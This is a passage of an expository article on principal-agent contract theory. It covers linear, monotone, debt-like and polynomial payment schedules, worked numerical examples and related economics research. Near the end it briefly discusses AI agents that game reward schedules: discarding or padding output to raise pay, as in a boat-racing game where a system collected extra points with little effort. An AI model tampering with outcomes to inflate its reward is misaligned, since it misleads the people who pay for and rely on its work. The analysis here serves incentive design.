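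That edge defines a new schedule that pays the agent 3/7 of the outcome, or (0, 3/7, 3), which is never less than the old schedule paid. The agent's known actions are therefore worth at least as much to it as before, and its best known payoff rises from 1/2 to 5/7 because action 2 now earns something for an outcome of 1. Under the new schedule every action lies on the line, so the principal receives exactly 4/3 for each unit the agent receives. Her guarantee is therefore 4/3 × 5/7, or about 0.95. Choosing the best share instead of 3/7 raises it to 1.07.

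The same construction works for any schedule worth considering. A line touches the shape at its worst point, and the whole shape lies on or below the line. Sometimes the line crosses the vertical axis above zero, so it is an affine schedule with a fixed payment. The principal can save money by dropping the fixed payment, since it does not affect the agent's choice.

Carroll's intuition is that the principal knows only a lower bound on the agent's payoff for sure, and a linear relationship is the best way to turn that into a lower bound on her own payoff. If every known action except idling can produce every outcome, only linear schedules are optimal. Offering the agent a menu of schedules does not improve the guarantee.

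### How much the theorem depends on its assumptions

The case for linear schedules depends on limited liability. Without it, the principal could sell the agent the project for 4, as in the first section, and guarantee herself that amount whatever other actions the agent had available.

For linear schedules to be optimal, the unknown actions also have to be varied enough. Carroll gets the same result when the principal allows for at most one extra action, but that action could be anything, including a lottery over the best and worst outcomes that takes the agent no effort. If the principal considers only small variations on the known actions, the worst point may lie inside the shape rather than on its edge, and the proof fails.

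The least realistic part of the model is that the agent may be able to produce output for free, and Carroll shows that the result holds without it. A linear schedule is still optimal if the principal knows that achieving a given expected outcome costs the agent at least some minimum, and that this minimum rises ever more steeply as the expected outcome grows. The same is true if she must promise the agent a minimum expected payoff.

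Private benefits reduce the guarantee more. Suppose an undesirable action could be worth up to b to the agent apart from any payment, perhaps because the agent keeps valuable data. Adding b to every cost turns this into the original problem, so a known action guarantees (√R − √(c + b))². In the running example, a private benefit of up to 1 cuts the best guarantee from 1.07 to 0.51. If b is 4, the highest welfare of any known action, no schedule guarantees the principal anything. Carroll therefore warns against using the model where the agent might be able to steal the whole output.

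### When only the averages are known

In their 2018 paper, Dütting and colleagues assume that the principal knows the cost and expected outcome of every action but not the probabilities of the different outcomes. Linear schedules again give the best worst-case guarantee in this setting.

Suppose the principal in the running example knows only that the three actions yield 0, 4 and 6 on average. A share of 1/2 still brings her 3, because that calculation didn't use the probabilities of the outcomes. Her payoff under the schedule (0, 0, 3) does depend on them. For example, action 2 might yield 7 with probability 4/7 and action 3 might yield 7 with probability 6/7, with both yielding 0 otherwise. After costs, the agent then keeps 5/7 from action 2 and 4/7 from action 3, so it takes action 2 and the principal gets 2.29.

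*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives a short proof based on the same all-or-nothing case. A gamble between zero and the top outcome can produce any average in between. If every action is such a gamble, only the payments for those two outcomes matter, so a schedule does exactly as well as the straight line joining those payments. The line does equally well under every other distribution with the same averages, while the original schedule may do worse. If the line slopes upward, dropping its fixed payment leaves a linear schedule that is at least as good for the principal. If it slopes downward, paying nothing is at least as good.

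This theorem supports economists' common practice of considering only linear schedules and then choosing the best share for the known actions. When the averages are known, this procedure is correct, and the answer in the example is still 3. Carroll cautions that his theorem cannot justify the practice, because protecting against unknown actions calls for a different share. The known-averages theorem, however, requires a complete list of actions.

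Zuo's main contribution is to extend the result to work with several measured parts, where a linear schedule pays a separate rate for each. There are many more ways to produce a given average in this case, and joining two end points no longer works. For each level of effort, Zuo instead takes the highest expected payment that any distribution with the right average could produce. He then finds the effort at which this payment exceeds the agent's cost by the most. At that point, some affine schedule touches the curve of highest payments from above and makes the agent choose that effort. Under at least one possible distribution, the original schedule leads to the same effort at the same expected payment, so its guarantee cannot be better than the affine schedule's. The argument holds only if effort varies continuously and its cost rises at an increasing rate.

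In this setting, the loss from using a linear schedule sometimes has an exact formula. For example, if the principal's benefit grows with the square root of effort and the agent's cost grows with the square of effort, the best linear schedule gives the principal 79% of the highest possible welfare.

### Teams

Zuo considers a principal who hires several agents to produce one joint outcome. If any agent makes no effort, nothing is produced. The agents know how their efforts affect the average outcome but not how outcomes vary around it. Zuo looks for *robust* equilibria, in which no agent would gain by changing its effort under any distribution with those averages. If even one agent's reward schedule is not affine, the only robust equilibrium is for every agent to make no effort.

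Whenever a schedule is not a straight line, some distribution of outcomes makes the expected payment flat around the current effort. For example, suppose the joint outcome lies between 0 and 10 and one agent gets a bonus if the outcome reaches 5. The team's current effort produces 6 on average, and this agent could ease off so that the average falls to 5.5. If the current effort yields 3 or 9 with equal chances, and the lower effort yields 2 or 9 with equal chances, the agent gets the bonus half the time either way, so it prefers to save the effort.

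Zero effort is always an equilibrium in this model, even with linear schedules, because no agent can produce anything alone. A non-affine schedule removes the guarantee that some other equilibrium survives every distribution. Agents with a decent idea of how outcomes vary could still work hard for a bonus, so the theorem does not predict that teams with bonuses will stop working.

Zuo also considers several principals who share one agent. Whatever schedules they start with, some set of affine schedules gives every principal at least as good a guarantee. This result does not show that the principals would settle on those schedules if each chose her own.

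### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Linear schedules are not the best choice under every kind of uncertainty. *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a principal who trusts her own view of how outcomes arise but does not know the agent's. In the main version, both parties know the cost and expected outcome of each level of effort, but the agent may believe anything about the spread of outcomes.

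The best schedule in this case has the form max(αx + β, 0). With a negative β, it works like a sales commission that starts only above a quota. Rosenthal gives an example in which outcomes can range from 0 to 160:

| Effort | Cost | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 40 |
| Medium | 5 | 80 |
| High | 20 | 120 |

The principal believes that each level of effort produces its expected outcome for certain. To get high effort with a linear schedule, she must pay a share of 15/40, or 3/8, which leaves her 75. Suppose she instead pays nothing up to 80 and gives the agent everything above it. Low effort is worth at most 20 to the agent, even if the agent believes that outcomes are all or nothing. High effort is worth at least 20 after costs. Assuming the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, it therefore chooses medium or high effort, depending on its beliefs. She expects to keep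 80 in both cases, since medium effort yields 80 and she pays nothing, while high effort yields 120 and she pays 40.

That advantage depends on the principal being right about the spread. Suppose medium effort yields 0 or 160 with equal chances, while high effort yields 120 for certain. The agent then keeps 35 from medium effort and 20 from high effort, so it chooses medium. The principal pays 40 on average for an average outcome of 80 and is left with 40. The linear schedule would have left her with 75.

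Linear schedules become optimal again when outcomes can range more widely, because an agent with extreme beliefs can then expect to earn more from a commission that starts at a quota. If outcomes in the example can reach 250, the principal can't do better than the 3/8 share, and Rosenthal shows that menus and random schedules don't help her. As a general rule, a linear schedule is optimal if the possible outcomes span a little over four times the range of the expected ones, with enough room at both ends.

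### When the agent can time its effort

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom derived linear schedules in 1987 without worst-case reasoning. Their agent works continuously and can adjust its effort at any moment as it sees results accumulate. Both parties dislike risk, and their attitude to a given gamble does not depend on how much money they have. The principal could base pay on the whole history of the work, but the optimal schedule is a constant plus a share of the final total.

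A simple version gives the size of the share. Let effort a add a to the expected total and cost the agent ka²/2, and let random noise with variance σ² affect the result. Write r for the agent's risk aversion, and let the principal be risk-neutral. A share α makes the agent choose a = α/k. It also exposes the agent to risk, which costs it rα²σ²/2. The two parties' combined payoff is therefore

α/k − α²/(2k) − rα²σ²/2,

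which is highest at α = 1/(1 + rkσ²).

The agent's share falls as the agent becomes more risk-averse, as the results become noisier and as extra effort becomes more expensive. If the agent is risk-neutral, the share is 1 and the agent in effect buys the project. In this model, the only reason to set the share below 1 is to insure the agent. A company that runs millions of AI tasks is probably close to risk-neutral about any one of them, so insuring it gives a user little reason to lower the share.

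The reason for a constant rate also applies to other agents. James Mirrlees showed that if the agent chooses its effort once and for all and the noise is normally distributed, the principal can come very close to the ideal with a flat wage and a severe penalty for a terrible result. A threshold like this works badly when the agent can see its results as they come in and adjust its effort. A salesperson who gets a bonus for making at least one sale in two weeks has no reason to work in the second week after making a sale in the first. With a higher target, a salesperson who has fallen hopelessly behind would also give up. A fixed rate per sale pays the same for the next sale after a good week or a bad one.

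Holmström and Milgrom suspected that linear rules are popular because of their "great robustness", but admitted that their model did not make this point as well as they would have liked. Carroll agrees that the model falls short, and attributes their result to the problem's unchanging structure, in which the best incentives for the remaining time never depend on what has already happened.

### Paying experts for information

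Worst-case reasoning also applies to regret, the gap between what the principal gets and what she could have got with full knowledge and control. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, use it for a company that hires experts to help it choose a project. Each expert can buy information at a cost the company never learns. The company hears their joint report, picks the project that looks best and pays them according to their forecast and the result.

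Outcomes are measured against the best project the company would have picked without advice, which counts as zero. Let H be the expected value of the information that an ideal plan would buy, before subtracting its cost. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that with n experts:

- no payment rule can keep the worst-case regret below nH/(n + 1), even if the company knows H;
- the only rule that achieves this figure pays each expert exactly 1/(n + 1) of the outcome, whatever forecast the experts gave, provided that the forecast allowed for the outcome that occurred.

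A single expert therefore gets half. Suppose the expert's share is α. If the information is free, the company gives away αH unnecessarily. If it costs slightly more than αH, the expert does not buy it, and the company loses almost all of the remaining (1 − α)H. The larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, at α = 1/2. With n experts, each with share α, the company gives away nαH if the information is free and loses (1 − α)H if the one expert who matters does not buy it. These losses are equal at α = 1/(n + 1).

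The guarantee weakens as the number of experts grows. With four experts, the company and each expert get a fifth, and the company's regret can be as high as 80% of H. The company can do better if it knows more about the experts. Suppose it knows that all four can buy the same information at the same price, and that a set of findings is worth nothing if an essential piece is missing. The worst-case regret then drops to 68% of H, and the best rule is still linear, with shares of about 32%, 16%, 11% and 8%. The shares differ even though the experts are identical, because it is cheaper for the company to make sure a few of them can afford the information than to raise everyone's share.

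These figures hold for the equilibrium that is best for the company, and there may be worse ones when there are several experts. The rule also doesn't limit experts' liability. They must pay the company their share of any loss, unless the company can always abandon a project without losing anything.

### Objections to designing for the worst case

One objection is that the worst case is too unlikely to matter. In the running example, the principal gets the guaranteed 1.07 when the agent has a free action that yields about 2.54 on average, just enough to draw it away from action 3. A principal might well doubt that such an action exists and resent paying to guard against it.

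Carroll suggests that people who cannot write down their problem precisely may settle for a schedule that does reasonably well across many rough versions of it. He does not insist that anyone actually maximises a worst-case payoff. His suggestion seems a fair defence of linear schedules as a class, but a weaker defence of the exact share √(c/R), which is right only for a principal who cares only about the guarantee.

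Regret is a less pessimistic standard, because it does not penalise a schedule for doing badly where no schedule could do well. It also favours linear pay in a related problem. Durandard and Ghersengorin (2024) study a regulator who decides which contracts a firm may offer its workers, without knowing what the workers can do or the firm's production costs. The rule that minimises the regulator's worst-case regret is a minimum piece rate, a floor on what workers earn per unit of output.

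Linear schedules suit a principal who cannot say which actions her list is missing, but she can sometimes do better if she has a definite idea of what might go wrong. Suppose the only missing action is a free one that yields 7 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Under (0, 0, 3) the agent would take it, leaving her 1. If she raises the payment for an outcome of 7 to about 3.43, the agent is willing to take action 3 again. She then keeps 3.14 whether or not the extra action exists, compared with 3 under the best linear schedule. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise accept that other rules can beat theirs when the principal has probabilities to work with. They reply that such probabilities are often impractical to obtain, and that finding the best rule for them may take too much computation.

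The strongest objection on Carroll's own terms is that the principal can improve her guarantee by choosing a schedule at random. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, show that the gain can be arbitrarily large. Randomizing helps because no single unknown action can be equally bad for every share the principal might choose.

The running example shows how large the gain can be. The principal draws a share α between 0 and 0.7, with probability density proportional to 1/(1 − α), and announces it before the agent acts. At each share she keeps (1 − α) times the expected outcome, and the factor 1 − α cancels against the density when her payoff is averaged over the draw. Her average payoff is therefore the area under the curve of expected outcomes from 0 to 0.7, divided by ln(1/0.3), which is about 1.20.

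By the earlier upper envelope argument, that area is also the amount by which the agent's payoff grows as its share rises from 0 to 0.7. With a share of 0, the agent gets at most 0. With a share of 0.7, it gets at least 6 × 0.7 − 2 = 2.2 from action 3, whatever else it can do. The area is therefore at least 2.2, which guarantees the principal 2.2/1.20, or about 1.83, compared with 1.07 for the best fixed share.

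The case for linear schedules still holds when the principal chooses a schedule at random. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that any random choice among schedules can be improved by making each of them linear. They also show that the principal does not have to commit to the schedule she draws. In the example, the most damaging set of actions is a version of the equal revenue construction, in which every share in the range gives her the same payoff, so she would have no reason to depart from the share she drew.

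The protection holds only if the agent's options are already fixed when the principal draws the share. If an AI supplier can learn its share and then build a cheaper model to suit it, the principal may face the worst case for whichever share is drawn, so the average guarantee is no better than that of the best fixed share.

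## Monotone schedules: removing the gain from hiding output

So far, neither party could alter an outcome once it had been drawn at random. Real agents sometimes can, as when a salesperson hides or cancels an order. Under a linear schedule this only costs the agent money, because a smaller outcome always means smaller pay. But an optimal schedule may pay less for a better outcome, and then the agent can gain by making its own results worse.

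### An optimal schedule that rewards hiding output

In their 2018 paper, Dütting and colleagues give an example with four actions and six outcomes:

| | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Cost | Expected outcome | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 4.99 | 2.99 |
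| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2.2 | 5.09 | 2.89 |

The optimal schedule pays about (0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04, 0) and induces action 3. The principal pays 2.04 on average and keeps 2.95, nearly all of the action's welfare.

The schedule pays most for an outcome of 5 and nothing for 5.2, the best outcome. The principal wants to keep the agent from choosing action 4, which costs 0.2 more than action 3 but adds only 0.1 to the expected outcome. Only action 4 can produce 5.2, so any payment for that outcome makes action 4 more attractive. A payment for 5.1 also favours action 4, though less strongly. Actions 3 and 4 are equally likely to produce a 5, and the two lower-cost actions are less likely to, so the schedule pays most for that outcome.

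If the agent can throw away part of the output, which economists call free disposal, it can turn a 5.1 or a 5.2 into a 5 and collect 3.93. It then effectively faces the running maximum of the schedule, (0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 3.93, 3.93), where the payment for each outcome is the highest that the original schedule offers for that outcome or any lower one. Action 4 always yields at least 5, so it now gives the agent a net 3.93 − 2.2 = 1.73, compared with 0.51 from action 3. The agent therefore takes action 4 and reduces any higher outcome to 5. The principal keeps 5 − 3.93 = 1.07, little more than a third of what she expected and about half of what she would get by paying nothing.

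The principal would do slightly better by replacing her schedule with its running maximum. The agent would take the same action for the same pay but would have no reason to discard output, so she would keep 1.16. The same replacement works for any schedule, so a principal whose agent can discard output loses nothing by considering only monotone schedules. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024), a study of how to learn schedules by trial, adopts the restriction for this reason.

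### What monotone schedules can induce

The best monotone schedule in the example pays 2.2 for any outcome of 5 or more and nothing otherwise. The agent then breaks even on action 4 and would lose money on actions 2 and 3, and the principal keeps 5.09 − 2.2 = 2.89. Removing the gain from discarding output costs her only 0.06.

She could still induce action 3 with a monotone schedule, but it would cost too much. She must pay at least as much for a 5.1 or a 5.2 as for a 5, which draws the agent to action 4. To prevent this, she has to pay for a 4.9 as well, and action 1 produces a 4.9 a quarter of the time at no cost. The cheapest monotone schedule that induces action 3 pays 2.22 for a 4.9 and 2.76 for anything higher. It costs 2.56 on average and leaves her 2.43.

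Dütting and colleagues also show which actions monotone schedules can induce. One distribution over outcomes *dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of output. Up to tie-breaking, some monotone schedule induces an action if and only if no mixture of the other actions has a lower average cost and a distribution that dominates the action's own.

Some actions can be induced by an unrestricted schedule but not by a monotone one. Suppose the running example, with outcomes 0, 1 and 7, also includes an action that costs 2 and always yields 1. An unrestricted principal can induce it by paying 2 for an outcome of 1 and nothing for the other outcomes. No monotone schedule can, because the existing action 2 costs only 1 and never yields less than 1, so the agent would be paid at least as much for taking it, at a lower cost.

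The principal would hardly want that action anyway. As with unrestricted schedules, the action with the highest welfare always passes the test, so the disadvantage of monotone schedules is mainly how much the principal must pay for it.

### Padding and the second constraint

An agent may also be able to make its output look better than it was. The monotone schedule above pays nothing for an outcome of 4.9 and 2.2 for an outcome of 5, so an agent that can add 0.1 of its own money to an outcome of 4.9 raises its payment by 2.2.

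That leads the agent to choose action 1. This action yields a 4.9 a quarter of the time, so after paying for the padding the agent makes 0.525 on average without doing any work. Action 2 now leaves it 0.34, action 3 leaves it 0.16 and action 4 still leaves it nothing. The principal keeps about 1.49, and again she would have done better to pay nothing.

To prevent this, a schedule's slope must be at most 1, so that what the principal keeps never falls as output rises. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2026) explain in *When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?* that otherwise a manager would inject money into the firm, or the investors would use their control of it to "burn" output.

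Dewatripont, Legros and Matthews (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Capital Structure Dynamics*, describe similar manipulations on both sides:

| If this party's share falls as output rises | The agent may | The principal may |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | destroy output | inject cash to inflate output |
| Principal | borrow secretly to inflate output | sabotage output |

In the six-outcome example, the principal cannot induce action 4 with a schedule whose slope is at most 1. Action 4 adds 0.1 to the expected outcome compared with action 3, so it can add at most 0.1 to the agent's expected pay, which is less than the extra cost of 0.2. The best schedule now gives the agent everything above 2.35 and induces action 3. Action 3 never yields less than 4.9, so the principal always keeps exactly 2.35.

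| Class | Best schedule | Agent's action | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | about (0, 0, 0.15, 3.93, 2.04, 0) | 3 | 2.95 |
| Monotone | 2.2 for an outcome of 5 or more | 4 | 2.89 |
| Monotone with a slope of at most 1 | everything above 2.35 | 3 | 2.35 |
| Linear | nothing | 1 | 2.01 |

The payoffs in the table are for an agent that does not alter the outcome. A linear schedule does badly here because the agent won't work for a share below 0.67, which leaves the principal only 1.63. Protecting against padding lowers her payoff by 0.54, nine times as much as protecting against discarding. Before she gives up the step schedule, she should therefore check whether the agent can pad its output.

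### When a better outcome is better evidence

The *likelihood ratio* of an outcome for two actions is the outcome's probability under the more costly action divided by its probability under the less costly one. The regularity condition mentioned earlier, the monotone likelihood ratio property, holds if this ratio never falls as the outcome improves, for every pair of actions.

The property implies that costlier actions dominate cheaper ones, but the reverse is not true. Dütting and colleagues give an example with outcomes 0, 1 and 2, where an idle agent produces each with probability 1/3 and a hard-working one produces them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. This could happen if the market collapses one time in three whatever the agent does. The likelihood ratios of hard work to idling are 1, 1/2 and 3/2, so the property fails because a mediocre result is stronger evidence of idling than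 a complete failure.

The monotone likelihood ratio property holds in the six-outcome example, but the optimal schedule there is not monotone. For instance, the likelihood ratios of action 4 to action 3 for the four highest outcomes are 0, 1, 3/2 and infinity. The property makes the top outcome the best evidence that the agent did not take a cheaper action, but paying for that outcome can also lead the agent to choose an action that costs too much.

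If the principal wants the costliest action, this danger disappears. Dütting and colleagues prove that under the property the cheapest way to induce that action, if any schedule can, is to pay only for the top outcome. The overall optimum takes the same form in three cases:

- There are only two outcomes.
- The property holds and welfare rises with cost, so the principal would welcome any costlier action that the agent preferred.
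- The property holds and the action that the principal wants to induce has a form of diminishing returns. For any cheaper and any costlier action, it dominates the mixture of the two that has the same average cost.

The six-outcome example fails the second condition because action 4 has lower welfare than action 3. If action 4 cost 2.05 instead of 2.2, it would have the highest welfare. The principal could then pay 8.2 for an outcome of 5.2 and nothing for any other outcome, and keep the full welfare of 3.04. This schedule is monotone, but so steep that an agent that could raise an outcome from 5.1 to 5.2 would earn 8.2 for adding 0.1.

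### Innes's theorem: debt and live-or-die schedules

*Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices* (Innes, 1990) gives the standard result on schedules with both constraints. In its model, a firm's investors are the principal and its manager is the agent. Both sides are risk-neutral, effort varies continuously and the monotone likelihood ratio property holds. Pay cannot be negative or exceed output.

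Clark (2017), in *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems*, writes out the two optimal schedules that Innes found. For an output of x, they are:

- without the slope constraint, a *live-or-die* schedule, which pays the manager nothing if x is below a threshold and all of x otherwise;
- with the slope constraint, max(0, x − D), where D is a fixed amount.

In the second case the investors receive D, or the whole output if it is less than D. This is ordinary debt, with the manager as the borrower.

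A live-or-die schedule gives both sides a strong motive to cheat. Suppose the threshold is 10. The investors get everything if output is 9.99, and the manager gets everything if it is 10. The manager can therefore collect 10 by adding 0.01, and the investors can keep almost 10 by destroying a little output.

The argument for debt compares any schedule that satisfies the constraints with a debt schedule, where D is set so that both have the same expected cost at the effort the investors want. Debt pays the manager nothing for outputs up to D, so it pays no more than the original schedule there. Above D, pay rises one for one with output, the fastest rate allowed, so once debt overtakes the original it stays ahead. Switching to debt therefore moves pay from low outputs to high ones without changing the average, which makes extra effort more rewarding under the likelihood ratio property. The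 investors can then raise D until the manager supplies just the effort they wanted, and keep the difference. Without the slope constraint, pay could be shifted further towards high outputs, until the manager received the whole output there.

The best schedule in the running example, (0, 0, 3), is debt with D = 4. Selling the project for 4 would give the agent (−4, −3, 3). Under debt the agent also owes 4, but never pays more than the outcome. Action 3 yields only 1 with probability 1/6, and the principal then collects 1 instead of 4, so her expected payoff is 3.5 rather than 4. This schedule already has a slope of at most 1, so neither constraint lowers her payoff here.

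### How well debt survives other changes

An agent's result is seldom the only evidence of its effort. A firm's investors, for instance, also see credit ratings and the performance of its competitors. Chaigneau and colleagues show that debt remains optimal when the contract can depend on such signals, and that a signal can affect only the repayment D. A good credit rating, for example, might lower D.

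Many informative signals have no effect. Suppose an audit proves that the manager caused a poor result by shirking. The investors cannot use this, because the manager is already getting nothing. Proof that a good result came from hard work is also useless, because the manager already keeps every extra unit. A signal matters only if it gives information about effort beyond the fact that output reached D.

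The case for debt depends more on the levels of output at which effort makes a difference. If the principal pays the agent one more unit whenever output reaches some level, her expected cost rises by the probability of reaching it, and the agent's incentive rises by the amount that effort increases this probability. If the incentive gained per unit of cost increases with output, she should concentrate pay at the highest outputs. *The form of incentive contracts* (2012) finds that debt is optimal in that case, and that a capped bonus is optimal if the ratio falls with output. Capped bonuses therefore suit work where effort mainly prevents failures and luck decides the biggest successes.

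Clark considers an agent with a limit on how much effort it can supply. Once the agent reaches that limit, a stronger incentive is wasted. The optimal schedule then gives the agent a fixed share of output above a threshold, and the share rises with the agent's capacity. Sales commissions with a quota have the same shape.

Debt works less well when the manager is risk-averse, because pay that can easily fall to zero carries a lot of risk. Dewatripont and colleagues show that renegotiation can solve this problem. In their model, the investor sees the manager's effort but cannot prove it in court, and the two can agree on a new contract before the results arrive. If the manager has all the bargaining power, debt is again optimal. The debt contract motivates the effort, and the new contract then shares the risk efficiently.

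Debt also encourages gambling, as Michael Jensen and William Meckling pointed out in 1976, because the agent keeps all the gains above D and bears none of the losses below it. The literature that Chaigneau and colleagues review is divided on how much this matters. Benjamin Hébert found in 2018 that debt stays optimal when a manager can change the spread of output as well as its average. In 2024, Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes made weaker assumptions about the cost of choosing a distribution of output and found that debt is generally not optimal.

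The schedule (0, 0, 3) in the previous section also had a poor worst-case guarantee because the agent could gamble without risking its reward. Both constraints protect the principal against tampering with a result, but not against reckless ways of producing one.

### The price of monotonicity

In the six-outcome example, the best monotone schedule comes within about 2% of the optimum. In the worst case, however, the approximation ratio can approach n − 1 for n actions. It cannot exceed n, because linear schedules are monotone and already achieve that bound.

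The construction starts from the equal revenue example, whose four actions had expected outcomes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. As in the three-outcome version, the first three actions produce either 1,000 or nothing. Action 4 yields 1,000.01 one time in a thousand and 1,000 otherwise. Dütting and colleagues then add a fifth action, which costs 1,000 and always yields 1,000.02. Its welfare is almost zero, and they include it only to tempt the agent.

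An unrestricted principal pays 996,300 for an outcome of 1,000.01 and nothing for any other outcome. Only action 4 can earn this payment. On average, the payment covers the action's cost and leaves the principal about 3.7.

A monotone schedule must pay at least as much for 1,000.02 as for 1,000.01. Action 5 always earns the payment for 1,000.02 and costs only 3.7 more than action 4, so that payment can exceed the average pay for action 4 by at most 3.7 before the agent prefers action 5. The same limit therefore applies to the payment for 1,000.01. A bonus of about 3.7 that arrives one time in a thousand is too small to motivate the agent, so the principal has to rely on the payment for 1,000. Action 3 also produces that outcome one time in ten, and to make action 4 worth its much higher cost, she has to pay about 999. She keeps about 1, and no other action brings her more. As the numbers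 in the construction become more extreme, the ratio for these five actions approaches 4.

As with the three-outcome version, this result matters less in practice than one might think from the number, because the gap closes if pay cannot exceed output. The unrestricted optimum is also unavailable if the agent can discard output, because the agent would take the fifth action, throw away 0.01 and collect 996,300 every time.

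### Do people offer schedules that pay less for more?

Monotone schedules could be common because principals fear manipulation, or because they don't think of non-monotone ones. In *The Use of Non-monotonic Contracts in a Single Period Game*, Flannery and Roberts (2018) tested whether students would offer a non-monotone schedule when it was optimal and the agent could not tamper with the outcome.

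The agent chooses between no effort and an effort that costs 12. Three times in four, the principal's revenue is 12 without effort and 36 with it. Otherwise it is 48 either way. Because effort doesn't affect the chance of 48, the optimal schedule pays nothing for that outcome. For outcomes 12, 36 and 48, it pays (0, 16, 0), which leaves the principal 27 on average. The best monotone schedule, (0, 16, 16), leaves her 23, and paying nothing leaves her 21. Debt is worse than paying nothing, because the principal has to set D at 20 or lower to induce effort, which leaves her at most 20. A capped bonus works better here because effort only prevents the worst outcome.

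Twenty-five principals faced human agents, and another 40 faced a computer that they knew would maximise its expected pay. Each played three practice rounds and five paid ones. In the paid rounds, principals offered more for an output of 36 than for one of 48 in 15% of their offers to humans and 33% of their offers to the computer. With the computer, the figure rose to 36% in the last three rounds.

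Even when the agent was a predictable machine, about two thirds of offers did not have the optimal shape. Fear of hidden output cannot explain this, because the agents could not hide any. Some principals probably did not find the optimal schedule. In an earlier experiment by Lukas, which Flannery and Roberts describe, principals only had to choose between two ready-made schedules, and most chose the non-monotone one. The result was weaker in a later version with more rounds, where principals chose the monotone schedule almost half the time.

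The lower figure with human agents seems to have another cause. Only 14% of the offers to humans made effort profitable for them, yet they worked hard in 40% of the paid rounds. They often did so when the offer roughly covered their costs and looked fair. Principals earned slightly more from humans than from the computer, though the difference was not statistically significant, so offering a person a conventional schedule was not much of a mistake. The sample was small and the stakes were about ten dollars, so the percentages are only a rough guide to behaviour in business.

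For a principal who hires software, the computer treatment is probably the closer comparison. In their 2024 survey, Dütting and colleagues suggest that programmed AI agents may show a "hyper-rationality" that is hard to attribute to people. Such an agent would not work for an offer that looked fair but left it no better off for working. It would also exploit any dip in the schedule by discarding output whenever that raised its reward.

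### What padding costs an AI agent

The research on padding concerns firms, where inflating output costs money. For example, a manager who secretly borrows to improve the accounts has to repay the loan. The limit of 1 on the slope depends on this cost. If an agent loses only k for each unit of false output, the slope must be at most k. If it loses nothing, every schedule that rises with output rewards false output, including a linear one.

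AI systems may well be closer to the case where tampering takes no effort. In the boat-racing game from the first section, the system could get the extra points with almost no effort, so a limit on the slope would have removed the gain only if it were set to zero. A steeper reward makes tampering worthwhile even when it takes a lot of effort. The principal then needs a better measure of the outcome, or some way to inspect the work before giving the reward.

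## Polynomial schedules: paying for spread, curvature and honest probabilities

Under a linear schedule, the agent's expected pay depends only on the average outcome. Under a polynomial schedule, such as ax + bx², it also depends on how widely outcomes spread around that average. The principal can use this to induce more actions than a linear schedule can, often at a lower cost. But a schedule that pays for spread also gives the agent a reason to gamble, so its value depends heavily on whether the agent is able to.

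### What each extra degree adds

The k-th *moment* of an outcome is the average of xᵏ. The first moment is the mean, and the second is the square of the mean plus the variance. Under the schedule a + bx + cx², the agent therefore expects

a + b × mean + c × (mean² + variance).

Each unit of variance raises the agent's expected reward if c is positive and lowers it if c is negative. Similarly, expected reward under a polynomial of degree d depends only on the first d moments.

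The running example has these moments:

| | Cost | Mean | Second moment | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 4 | 25 | 9 |
| Action 3 | 2 | 6 | 41 | 5 |

Action 3 costs the agent 1 more than action 2, so the schedule must pay at least 1 more on average for action 3. The mean of x is 2 higher under action 3, so the smallest share of x that works is 1/2, which costs the principal 3 on average. The mean of x² is 16 higher (41 rather than 25), so a multiple of x² can be as small as 1/16. The schedule x²/16 costs the principal 41/16 = 2.5625 on average and leaves her 3.4375.

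The saving comes from paying less for an outcome of 1, which is mostly a sign of action 2. A linear schedule pays seven times as much for a 7 as for a 1, while x²/16 pays 49 times as much. Higher powers increase this ratio further, and x³/114 leaves her 3.49. A combination of powers, (x² − x)/14, reaches the optimum exactly because it pays (0, 0, 3).

| Schedule | Pay for 0, 1 and 7 | Expected pay, action 2 | Expected pay, action 3 | Principal's payoff |
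|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0, 0.5, 3.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| x²/16 | 0, 0.06, 3.06 | 1.56 | 2.56 | 3.44 |
| (x² − x)/14 | 0, 0, 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The quadratic x²/16 is probably the more useful of the two. Its reward never falls as the outcome rises, so the agent has no reason to discard output. Its slope also stays below 1 for outcomes up to 7, so the agent has no reason to pad output at its own expense.

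### Which actions a polynomial can induce

Write Mₖ(i) for the k-th moment of action i, and let the schedule be a₀ + a₁x + … + a_d xᵈ. The agent prefers action i to action j if

a₁(M₁(i) − M₁(j)) + … + a_d(M_d(i) − M_d(j)) ≥ cᵢ − cⱼ.

The constant a₀ cancels out. Suppose some mixture of the other actions has the same first d moments as action i. Averaging the inequalities with the mixture's weights makes the left side zero, so if the mixture costs less than action i, no polynomial of degree d can induce the action. Conversely, by linear programming duality, if no cheaper mixture matches the first d moments, suitable coefficients exist, up to tie-breaking.

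Those coefficients may make some payments negative. The principal can raise a₀ until every payment is at least zero without changing the agent's choice. So if the schedule can include a constant, limited liability affects how much she must pay to induce an action, but not whether she can induce it.

In the earlier example with certain outcomes of 1, 3 and 6, no linear schedule induces the middle action, because a mixture of the other two has the same mean at a lower cost. That mixture has a second moment of 15, compared with 9 for a certain 3, so a quadratic schedule can penalise the spread. The schedule (x − 1)(6 − x)/6 induces the middle action by paying 1 for an outcome of 3 and nothing for 1 or 6.

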